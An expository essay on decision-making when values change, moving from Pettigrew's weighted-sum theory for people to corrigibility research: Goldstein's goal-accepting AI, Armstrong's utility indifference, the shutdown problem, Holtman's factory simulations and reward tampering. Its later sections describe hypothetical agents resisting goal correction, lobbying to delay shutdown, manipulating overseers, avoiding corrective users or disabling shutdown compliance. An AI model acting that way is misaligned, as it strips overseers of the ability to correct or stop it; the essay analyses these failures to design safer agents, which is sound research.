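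Pettigrew's solution is to match differences in utility across time. Suppose Aneri, after some years in the police, judges that a police life with chocolate has risen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer one life to another. The size of that earlier preference gives the size of the rise on her old scale. Two such judgments, about different outcomes, fix the zero and the unit of her new scale relative to the old one. She only has to compare differences, not sense how strong a desire is in absolute terms.

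The method seems workable for someone looking back, but Aneri needs the scores before she chooses, when the self who could compare the gaps doesn't yet exist. She would have to predict that self's judgments, so the method is subject to the uncertainty that Paul describes. It also doesn't help with the simpleton, who has no gaps to compare.

### What a person owes her past selves

Aneri gave her past selves no weight. Pettigrew tests that choice with Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If every year of her life had equal weight and her feelings were always equally strong, ten past years of wanting music would cancel out ten future years of wanting physics, but most people would tell her to study physics.

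If past utilities never counted, someone who changed her mind in her last hours could reverse a lifetime's wishes about her estate, with hardly any future selves left to benefit. Pettigrew argues that a person may give her past selves some weight, and sometimes must. He bases this on a "Beneficiary Principle", under which someone who has gained from another person's sacrifices is obliged to give some weight to what that person valued. The principle can also apply within one life. If Blandine's earlier selves gave up their evenings to earn the money for her degree, she owes them something that she wouldn't owe if they had merely daydreamed about fame.

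The nobleman's wife could take this principle into account. If the young man went without luxuries for years to keep the estate free of debt, the older man benefits and can't simply dismiss what the sacrifice was for. But the principle doesn't determine how much he owes his younger self, and a miserly young man could use it to burden his later selves with obligations they never asked for.

### Weights that favour the present self

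The weighted sum seems to share the experienced-sum rule's preference for becoming someone easy to please. Pettigrew acknowledges that if all selves have equal weight, a person should often choose the career that best shapes her values to fit it. However, giving weight to the present self offers some protection. If the greenhouse agent refuses the Simpleton Gambit, its present and later selves all score its life at 0.6 a step. If it accepts, the present self scores that life at 0.1 and the simpleton scores it at 1. If the present self has weight α, accepting is worth 0.1α + (1 − α), which is more than 0.6 only if α is below about 0.44.

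As a further remedy, Pettigrew gives a self more weight the closer its utility function is to the present one. A self with extreme values has a very high score for its own life, but its very low weight can offset this. Parfit offered a reason for such a rule that doesn't depend on avoiding bad results. If what ties a person to her future is a chain of shared memories, aims and values, she may reasonably care less about a future self as these ties weaken.

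Pettigrew doubts that higher-order preferences provide a better basis for the weights. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more about fun. Giang could give extra weight to the self he would like to become, and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something similar. But people's wishes about their own values often change along with those values, and then Giang would have to decide which of his wishes to follow. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher preference should always win when two levels conflict.

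If weights depend on closeness, each self gives its own function the most weight, so earlier and later selves can again disagree about what to do. Suppose each of the nobleman's two selves gives its own function a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. The young man scores signing at 7.6 and not signing at 2.4, so he signs. The older man scores keeping to the document at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and revoking it at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so he asks his wife to revoke it. He could end up paying a lawyer once to draw up the document and again to cancel it.

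This doesn't happen with every such set of weights. At 0.6 and 0.4, the older man scores keeping to the document at 5.2 and revoking it at 4.8, so he keeps to it. To rule out conflict in every case, all the selves would have to give the same relative weights to the same past, present and future selves. They would then share one combined function, as an experienced-sum agent's selves do. But they could no longer give extra weight to whichever self is deciding, so this weighting would protect the young man's values only if the older man agreed to go on protecting them.

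Arif Ahmed made a related objection to Parfit, that someone who discounts her future selves in this way can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. The nobleman who signs and the nobleman who revokes have different values, and each acts well by his own values. Two people with opposite tastes could lose money to the same lawyer, and nobody would call either irrational.

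The reply explains why no individual self has made a mistake, but it fits awkwardly with the idea that the person is a collective. A company has a problem if its successive boards pay to cancel one another's contracts, even if every board votes sensibly. If the collective makes the decisions, as the theory holds, then its losses count against the way it makes them.

### When every self prefers another plan

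Economists often avoid weights by using a weaker test. They call a plan Pareto inefficient if some other plan is better by every self's utility function. The test needs no common scale, because it doesn't involve weighing one self's gain against another's loss. But it leaves many conflicts unresolved. In the A/B game it rules out only BA, which both functions rank below BB, so AA, AB and BB all remain.

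Even so, the sophisticated agent can fail it. Shefrin presents an example of Peter Hammond's in which the first self can choose c immediately or leave a second self to choose between a and b. From best to worst, the first self ranks the options b, c, a, and the second ranks them a, b, c. The sophisticated agent foresees that its second self would pick a, so it chooses c, even though both selves prefer b to c.

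Consistent planning fails here because the second self has no reason to pass up a, but the weighted sum might give it one. Suppose the first self scores b, c and a at 3, 2 and 0, while the second scores a, b and c at 3, 2 and 0. If the second self gives the first self's function a weight of w, it picks b when 3w + 2(1 − w) > 3(1 − w), or w > 1/4. If it gives the past no weight, it picks a, so the first self again has to settle for c. The weight given to the past self therefore also affects whether the second self gets something it prefers to c.

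The four days of exercise were an example of the same failure under hyperbolic discounting. For a person spending a fixed lifetime wealth, Shefrin proves that there is a plan with less consumption at every date before the last that every self would prefer to the consistent plan. The consumer with 12 units of wealth, logarithmic utility and β = 0.5 has a consistent plan of consuming 6, 4 and 2. If she consumed 5.5, 3.9 and 2.6 instead, her first self's utility would rise from about 2.83 to 2.86 and her second self's from about 1.73 to 1.84. Her third self would also be better off, with more to consume.

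She can't achieve the better plan by restraining herself only in the first period. If she leaves 6.5 for later, her second self will consume about 4.3 of it, and her first self's utility will be slightly lower than under the consistent plan. The better plan requires her first and second selves to each give something up, so she needs either a way to lock it in or the resolve to keep to it.

The test is hard to apply when the choice determines who will exist. Aneri's present self prefers conservation to police work, but the police officer she might become would prefer police work. If she chooses conservation, that officer never exists, and the test does not settle whether the officer's ranking should block the plan. Even with a fixed set of selves, an efficient plan may be terrible for one of them.

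### An AI that accepts new goals

Goal preservation is a problem for people who build artificial agents and later find that they gave them the wrong goal. They want agents to be "corrigible", meaning that the agents let people change their goals. In a draft, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed building agents that maximise Pettigrew's weighted sum.

His example is an AI that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can keep this utility function and make 500 more, or let its designers give it a new function that values each staple at 10, in which case it will make 500 staples.

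| Choice | Present function's score | Later function's score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip function | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple function | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An ordinary agent refuses because it values refusing at 1,000 and accepting at 500. The averaging agent also values refusing at 1,000, but it accepts because it values accepting at 2,750. It still accepts if it is only 90% sure that each choice will lead to the utility function it expects, since accepting is then worth 2,525 and refusing 925.

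The agent accepts only because the new function uses bigger numbers. If staples were worth 1 each, accepting would give an average of 500 and the agent would refuse. In this example, a staple has to be worth more than 3 for the agent to accept. Goldstein calls this requirement "sweetening" and suggests starting AIs with dull utility functions, to leave room for richer ones. But each new correction would need more sweetening. If every correction took the same form, the value of a unit would have to more than triple each time, and would be above 59,000 after ten corrections.

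Sweetening also gives the agent a reason to interfere. Goldstein points out that the agent would gain by making paperclips worth 10 each under its later function, or by manipulating people into doing this for it. Suppose the effort left it able to make only 100 more paperclips instead of 500. It would end up with 600 paperclips, worth 600 under its present function and 6,000 under its later one. The average is 3,300, more than it would get by honestly accepting the staple function.

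He considers two repairs. The first lowers the weight of a later function as its scores rise. If X is the new function's score for the 500 staples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its goal and switching when its present function has the weight

λ = (X − 1,000) / (X − 500).

For X = 5,000 this is about 0.89, and for X = 50,000 about 0.99. The agent then gains nothing by switching to a utility function that assigns higher values. But the right weight depends on what the agent would produce under each goal, so the designers or the agent would have to estimate that output correctly for every change. An error would make the agent either resist the change or seek it out, depending on the direction of the error.

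The second repair counts later functions only when the agent evaluates actions that take little effort, and uses its present function alone for all others. The agent might measure effort by the computation an action uses. Later functions would then count when it considers accepting an offer from the designers, which is easy, but not when it considers a campaign of manipulation, which is hard. Goldstein admits that many small, easy manipulations could add up to a large one, and that the repair fails if the agent can rewrite itself with little effort.

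One reader of the draft asked how the measure of effort would work in practice. Another asked whether a sufficiently reflective agent of this kind is just an ordinary maximiser with a more complicated utility function. It is if the weights are fixed, because the weighted sum is then a single function of the whole history. The agent would have the usual reason to protect that function and its weights, so people could change the goals inside the sum but not the way they are combined.

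Goldstein also assumes that after a change the AI gives its old utility function no weight, because otherwise the old goals would limit how far people could change it. He therefore wants his agents to ignore the claims of past utility functions, which Pettigrew defends for people. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, instead turns nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates. It does this using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent the updates without any loss.

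### A system that changes the person it serves

The weights are hardest to justify when someone else chooses how a person will change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein usually test a nudge, a small change in how options are presented, by asking whether it makes people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew, in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes up Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudge can pass this test by changing the values people judge by. Someone nudged into parenthood may approve of the nudge afterwards only because parenthood changed her values. Pettigrew tries to base a better test on his weighted sum.

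Carroll and colleagues study the same problem for AI systems. In the standard decision process, a system observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward from one fixed function. Their model extends this by letting the person's reward function θ_t change. The system's action a_t affects both the next state of the world and the next function, θ_{t+1}. Every course of action therefore produces a sequence of functions as well as a sequence of events, and the designers must decide which functions should score which events.

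They compare eight answers. The table applies each one to Bob and the conspiracy theories, with the same five steps and scores as before. The earlier Bob scores each showing −100, the later Bob scores it +100, and doing nothing scores 0. The table assumes that Bob wouldn't change without the system.

| What the system maximises | Does it show Bob conspiracy theories at every step? |
|---|---|
| Each step scored by the function Bob has then | Yes, for 300 |
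| All steps scored by his final function | Yes, for 500 |
| All steps scored by his initial function | No, the score would be −500 |
| Each step scored by the function he would have had without the system | No, −500 |
| Each step scored by his function then, but only among actions that leave his functions as they would have been | No, because showing them would change him |
| The present step alone, scored by his present function | No, the first step would score −100 |
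| All steps scored by one function that the designers privilege | It depends on the function |
| The best option among those that no function ranks below doing nothing | No, the earlier Bob objects |

The cautious objectives seem to work well in Bob's case, but they have drawbacks in others. If the same numbers applied to a man who hates his first piano lesson but would come to love playing, most of these objectives would stop a teacher from offering the lesson. Scoring everything by his initial utility function would hold him to his first tastes for life. Using the functions he would have had without the system is no safer if he would otherwise have fallen under worse influences.

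A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to plan a change in Bob, but it can still cause one. If he would mildly enjoy the first video, the system would show it to him even if it led to an obsession. The final objective in the table is close to the economists' efficiency test, with doing nothing as a fallback. It prevents the system from benefiting one Bob at another's expense, but the more functions it has to satisfy, the more likely they are to rule out every useful action. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

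The weighted sum still requires this choice. If the initial Bob has weight α and the final Bob has weight 1 − α, showing him the theories at every step scores −500α + 500(1 − α), so the system does it whenever α is below one half. Aneri can choose α for herself and live with the result, but whoever builds the system chooses it for Bob and may profit from how the system changes him.

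## Making an agent neutral about changes to its utility function

Goldstein's AI accepts a new goal because it gains from accepting, so it also has a reason to push for changes that suit it. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed an agent that neither gains nor loses if other people change its utility function, so it doesn't resist or seek the change.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes how an agent with a shutdown button should behave. The agent should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, then shut down. It shouldn't try to cause or prevent the press, and any machines it builds should obey the button too. Arbital's reference page *Utility indifference* applies the same aim to any switch between two utility functions.

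### Crediting the agent for what it loses

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with an AI whose motives people don't fully understand and a guard who can blow it up if it misbehaves. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator first, but one that valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on would have no reason to. People could make an AI indifferent without understanding its utility function, by adding a correction to the utility it assigns to histories that contain the explosion.

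Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the correction to changes of goal. Suppose a signal tells an agent to replace its utility function u with v. After the change, the agent's score is

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u),

where u → v means that the signal gets through and u → u means that something blocks it. The agent scores the future by v, subtracts what it expects by v, and adds what it would have expected by u without the change. Its later actions can't alter the two expectations, so after the change it simply maximises v.

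If the agent expects a utility of 10 under u without the change and 4 under v with it, the credit is 10 − 4 = 6, which brings its total with the change back to 10. Giving up 1 unit of utility to prevent the change would leave it with 9, so it refuses. Giving up 1 unit to cause the change would lower its expected utility under u to 9 and the credit to 5, so its total would again be 9. If v were easy to satisfy and the agent expected 100 under it, the credit would be −90 and the total would still be 10. The agent therefore has no reason to seek the Simpleton Gambit, or to inflate the value of paperclips under its later function as Goldstein's AI might.

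To use the formula, the agent must work out what it would expect without the change, even if it is certain that people will send the signal. Armstrong solves this by passing the signal through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Without that chance, the calculation might have to divide zero by zero. The device also identifies the changes that the agent should accept. The agent gets no credit if a hacker rewrites the function by some other route, so it still has a reason to resist.

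### Planning for a future that won't come

Before the change, the agent expects the same total whether the signal gets through or not, and that total depends only on what it would achieve by u without the change. At step t it therefore chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(u_t | a, u_t → u_t).

An agent that is neutral about changes to its utility function plans as if the function will never change. If it plays the A/B game and knows that people will replace u_1 with u_2 after the first letter, it still sends A first, as the naive agent does, because AA would be the best result without the change. Unlike the naive agent, it knows that it will then send B.

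It will also pay up to 2 for the tool that raises the score of AA to 12, even though it is certain never to use the tool. An agent that forecasts correctly normally has no reason to buy an option it won't use, but that result assumes that its utility depends only on what happens, and this agent's utility includes the credit, which depends on what would have happened. So Heinisch's complaint about Agent 1 also applies to this agent, and a better forecast won't help.

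Armstrong proves a general version. Suppose the agent can raise its current utility function, u, by 5 now or by 6 later, but not both, and its utility function will change before the later opportunity. The agent waits for the 6. When the opportunity comes, it no longer cares about u, so it doesn't take it.

Designers could instead try to make the agent believe that the change won't happen. Armstrong rejects this because the belief is hard to define precisely and because giving a powerful AI false beliefs could have unpredictable effects. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows that adjusting rewards can produce the same behaviour as the false belief. If an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, as an agent certain of tails would, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

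Sometimes designers don't want an agent to prepare for its next goal. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, a robot gives wristbands to concertgoers it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to people who wear them. It earns 1 for each drink it serves, and loses 1 if it asks for ID or if one of the occasional human checks catches a mistake. To maximise its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance.

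When the robot moves to the bar, it receives a credit that cancels what it expects to gain from serving drinks. With this credit, the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves drinks afterwards.

### Where the credit fails

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown in a model where the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. Its utility function is normally U_N, but becomes U_S after a press. If the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down and the reward is too low, it will try to prevent the press. If the reward is too high, it may do harm so that people will want to shut it down. The credit removes both incentives, but Soares and colleagues found that it creates two new problems.

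One problem is that the agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown button is worth 99 under U_N, and software that ignores it is worth 100. If someone presses the button and the machines don't stop, the damage scores −1,000 under U_S. The credit replaces that −1,000 with 100, so the agent writes the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the gain and however large the damage.

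The other problem is that the agent may use the button to "manage the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press would be 10. The credit gives it the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm, and would give up any amount of utility below 5 to do so. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

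The agent builds the arm because the credit averages over every history without a press. Designers can avoid this by calculating the credit at the moment of the press, using what the agent knows by then. The arm presses the button after the coin has landed tails, when the agent could expect only 0 without the press. The credit then brings its total to 0, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

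However, calculating the credit late can cause a different problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a credit equal to what the agent expects once it has reached the button. If this is 6, but the agent could expect 8 by taking a route that avoids the button, it has a reason to take that route. The paper suggests basing the credit on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which here is 8.

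LessWrong's entry *utility indifference* describes a similar formula and reports that researchers now think it is flawed because it subtracts the new function's expected score. Lowering that expectation by one unit raises the agent's credit by one unit, so the agent would gain if it could make its prospects look worse than they were and then do better. Armstrong's proof excludes this by assuming that the expectation is accurate.

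### Repairs tested in a simulated factory

Soares and colleagues' model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) places it inside the world. The agent then has the usual incentive to preserve its goals, so it protects its whole utility function, including the part that takes over after the button is pressed.

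Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and makes up to ten cars at each step. An electric car always earns 1, while a petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol-car production, and −2 afterwards. They will press the button after step 6, but the agent can make one fewer car to lobby for an earlier or later press.

Without a credit, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. If each lobbying effort delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the button stays unpressed for the whole run. When the agent calculates a credit at the moment of the press, it doesn't lobby at any of the strengths in Holtman's comparison.

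But the agent still prepares badly. At step 6 it halts production to install an upgrade that doubles its output of petrol cars, although it can predict that people are about to press the button. It loses ten petrol cars, worth 20, for an upgrade it never uses.

In another run, something will disable electric production at step 10 unless the agent prevents this at step 3 by making one fewer car. The agent doesn't prevent it, so after the press it makes electric cars for three steps and then makes nothing.

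Holtman's repair adds a penalty of 10,000 to the agent's normal function whenever an agent with the new function could expect less than 5 from the current state. The agent now gives up one car to protect electric production. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. However, it secures only a minimum level of what the new function measures. That function counts finished cars, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to ensure that a separate plant making petrol engines can be stopped.

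Another option is to give the agent only 90% of the credit. The agent then avoids building a second petrol line that it can't stop, but it also gains a weak incentive to lobby. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar small adjustment for a different reason. With an exact credit, the agent wouldn't expect to lose anything by deleting the credit from its program. Perfect neutrality is therefore fragile, and making it more stable gives the agent a slight stake in whether its utility function changes.

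Bribes are another danger. In Holtman's simulation, an outsider who offers six petrol cars can get the agent to delete its credit, after which it starts to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its own function, the bribe has to be over 5,000 cars. But too high a penalty would lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely accidents, and would let blackmailers profit from threats that are barely credible.

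*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) adds an input terminal to the design so that people can keep updating the agent's utility function. Holtman claims only that the extended design will "partially, and sometimes fully" suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate those people, and describes the agent's lack of foresight as a kind of "bureaucratic blindness".

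### Agents that ignore coming changes

Designers can get similar behaviour without a credit by making the agent ignore the change when it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares agents that consider their later inconsistency with agents that ignore it. Both judge the future by their current function, so they correspond to the sophisticated and naive agents respectively, but here the designers choose the naive forecast deliberately.

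The paper's example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's stored utility function wrongly rewards rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Adds up the rewards from whatever function it will have at each step | Makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
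| Uses its current function and considers the coming change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores the coming change | Doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the function, and collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores the change, like any naive agent, has no reason to protect its utility function. This result requires that the stored function affect the world only through the agent's choices, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Predicting the behaviour of the agent that considers changes also requires that the function carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, that agent might alter its function just to learn from the user's reaction.

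The better design depends on whether protecting the utility function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. An agent that is neutral about every change won't guard against a memory fault or a hacker. Armstrong's credit is more selective because it covers only the approved signal.

The training method may also affect which kind of agent designers get. The paper suggests that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best actions will follow, may naturally produce agents that ignore changes. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent actually takes afterward, may produce agents that consider them.

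The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a related approach to shutdown that uses neither a credit nor a false assumption. His proposed agents have preferences only between trajectories of equal length. Such an agent would rather make five paperclips than three before a shutdown at step 10, but it has no preference between either result and making fifty by step 100. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The reward function, called DReST, encouraged them to choose at random among the available lengths. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality, which is highest when every length is equally likely, and usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of the same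 length. They concluded that the method may be promising. But with two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent still presses the button to prolong half of its games.

### Learning values without steering the lesson

A neutral agent accepts a new utility function but doesn't help people find the right one. An agent that is unsure what its utility function should be, such as the one Dewey proposes, has a reason to ask people, but it may also try to influence their answer.

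Armstrong imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it predicts that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask, even though it scores each future by the beliefs it would have in that future.

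The fault is that the agent can predict the answer but hasn't yet changed its beliefs about what is right. If P(u) is the probability that u is the right function, Armstrong requires that for every action a and every candidate u,

E[P(u | a)] = P(u).

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An answer may still move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must not expect any action to change that probability on average. In the example, the agent should already be certain that cake is right, so it would score 1 whether or not it asked.

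This condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about what is right, it will make three of the easier thing and expect 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder thing is right, it will make one of that and score 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid the source, although the probability of each function stays at 0.5. Armstrong's full condition must hold for every fact h:

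E[P(u | h, a)] = P(u | h).

If cakes turn out to be harder, for example, the agent should already expect cake to be right, so that it has nothing to gain by avoiding the source. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

An agent that can steer its learning may do something worse than avoid questions. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that it may choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse by every utility function it might learn. Suppose the first of two plans leads to an outcome worth 3 by u and 8 by v, and the agent learns that u is right. The second leads to an outcome worth 2 by u and 7 by v, and the agent learns that v is right. The agent scores each plan by the function it would learn under that plan, so it chooses the second, which scores 7 instead of 3, although the outcome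 is worse by both functions.

The paper recommends learning processes that the agent can't influence, but designers must define these rigorously in advance. For example, if the agent learns by asking a parent, the designers have to define "asking" and "parent".

One method is to give the agent the utility function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's robot, the reward for serving a drink could depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. The robot doesn't have to check everyone, but it no longer gains by handing out extra wristbands. It gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

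Another method is to have the agent treat what people tell it as evidence about the utility function they intend. In the grid world, if such an agent knows it can trust the user, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

Unlike a neutral agent, agents of both kinds can prepare for several possible goals, but they may ignore a real correction. An agent that learns from evidence may dismiss the correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes. An agent that uses a fixed policy may ignore a correction that people wouldn't have made under that policy. Either might also seek information in harmful ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

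Soares and colleagues give an example of a mistake that learning can't fix. If designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests combining the two approaches. The agent would learn and plan ahead, but ignore possible changes to its learning process, so that people could still replace that process.

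### What neutrality costs

In the A/B game, the neutral agent sends AB and the sophisticated agent sends BB. The neutral agent does worse by u_1, which scores AB at −1 and BB at 1, but better by u_2, which scores AB at 10 and BB at 1. If people replaced u_1 because it was the wrong function, they should judge the results by u_2. The sophisticated agent chose its first letter to limit the effect of their correction. If it could have blocked the correction, it would have sent AA, worth −1 by u_2.

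The neutral agent does better here partly by luck, because its first letter suits the new function. If AB were worth 0 under u_2 instead of 10, people would have been better off with the sophisticated agent.

Holtman's factory shows roughly how large the losses are. By the standard people adopt after step 6, each step of petrol production is worth −20 and each step of electric production is worth 10. An agent that keeps the button unpressed therefore loses them up to 30 per step for the remaining 19 steps, while the useless upgrade is a single loss of 20. Waste is limited to what the agent controls before the change, but the losses from resistance continue for as long as the agent can keep resisting.

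Poor preparation can do much more harm than waste. The neutral agent in the factory permanently gives up electric production to save one car worth 2, and Soares and colleagues' result puts no limit on such losses. A minimum like Holtman's can prevent the worst of them, but designers have to know in advance what the new goal will need. That is easier for shutdown, though designers must still define what counts as stopping safely. It is much harder for a goal that nobody has chosen yet, so designers who expect to make such a correction have more reason to want an agent that learns.
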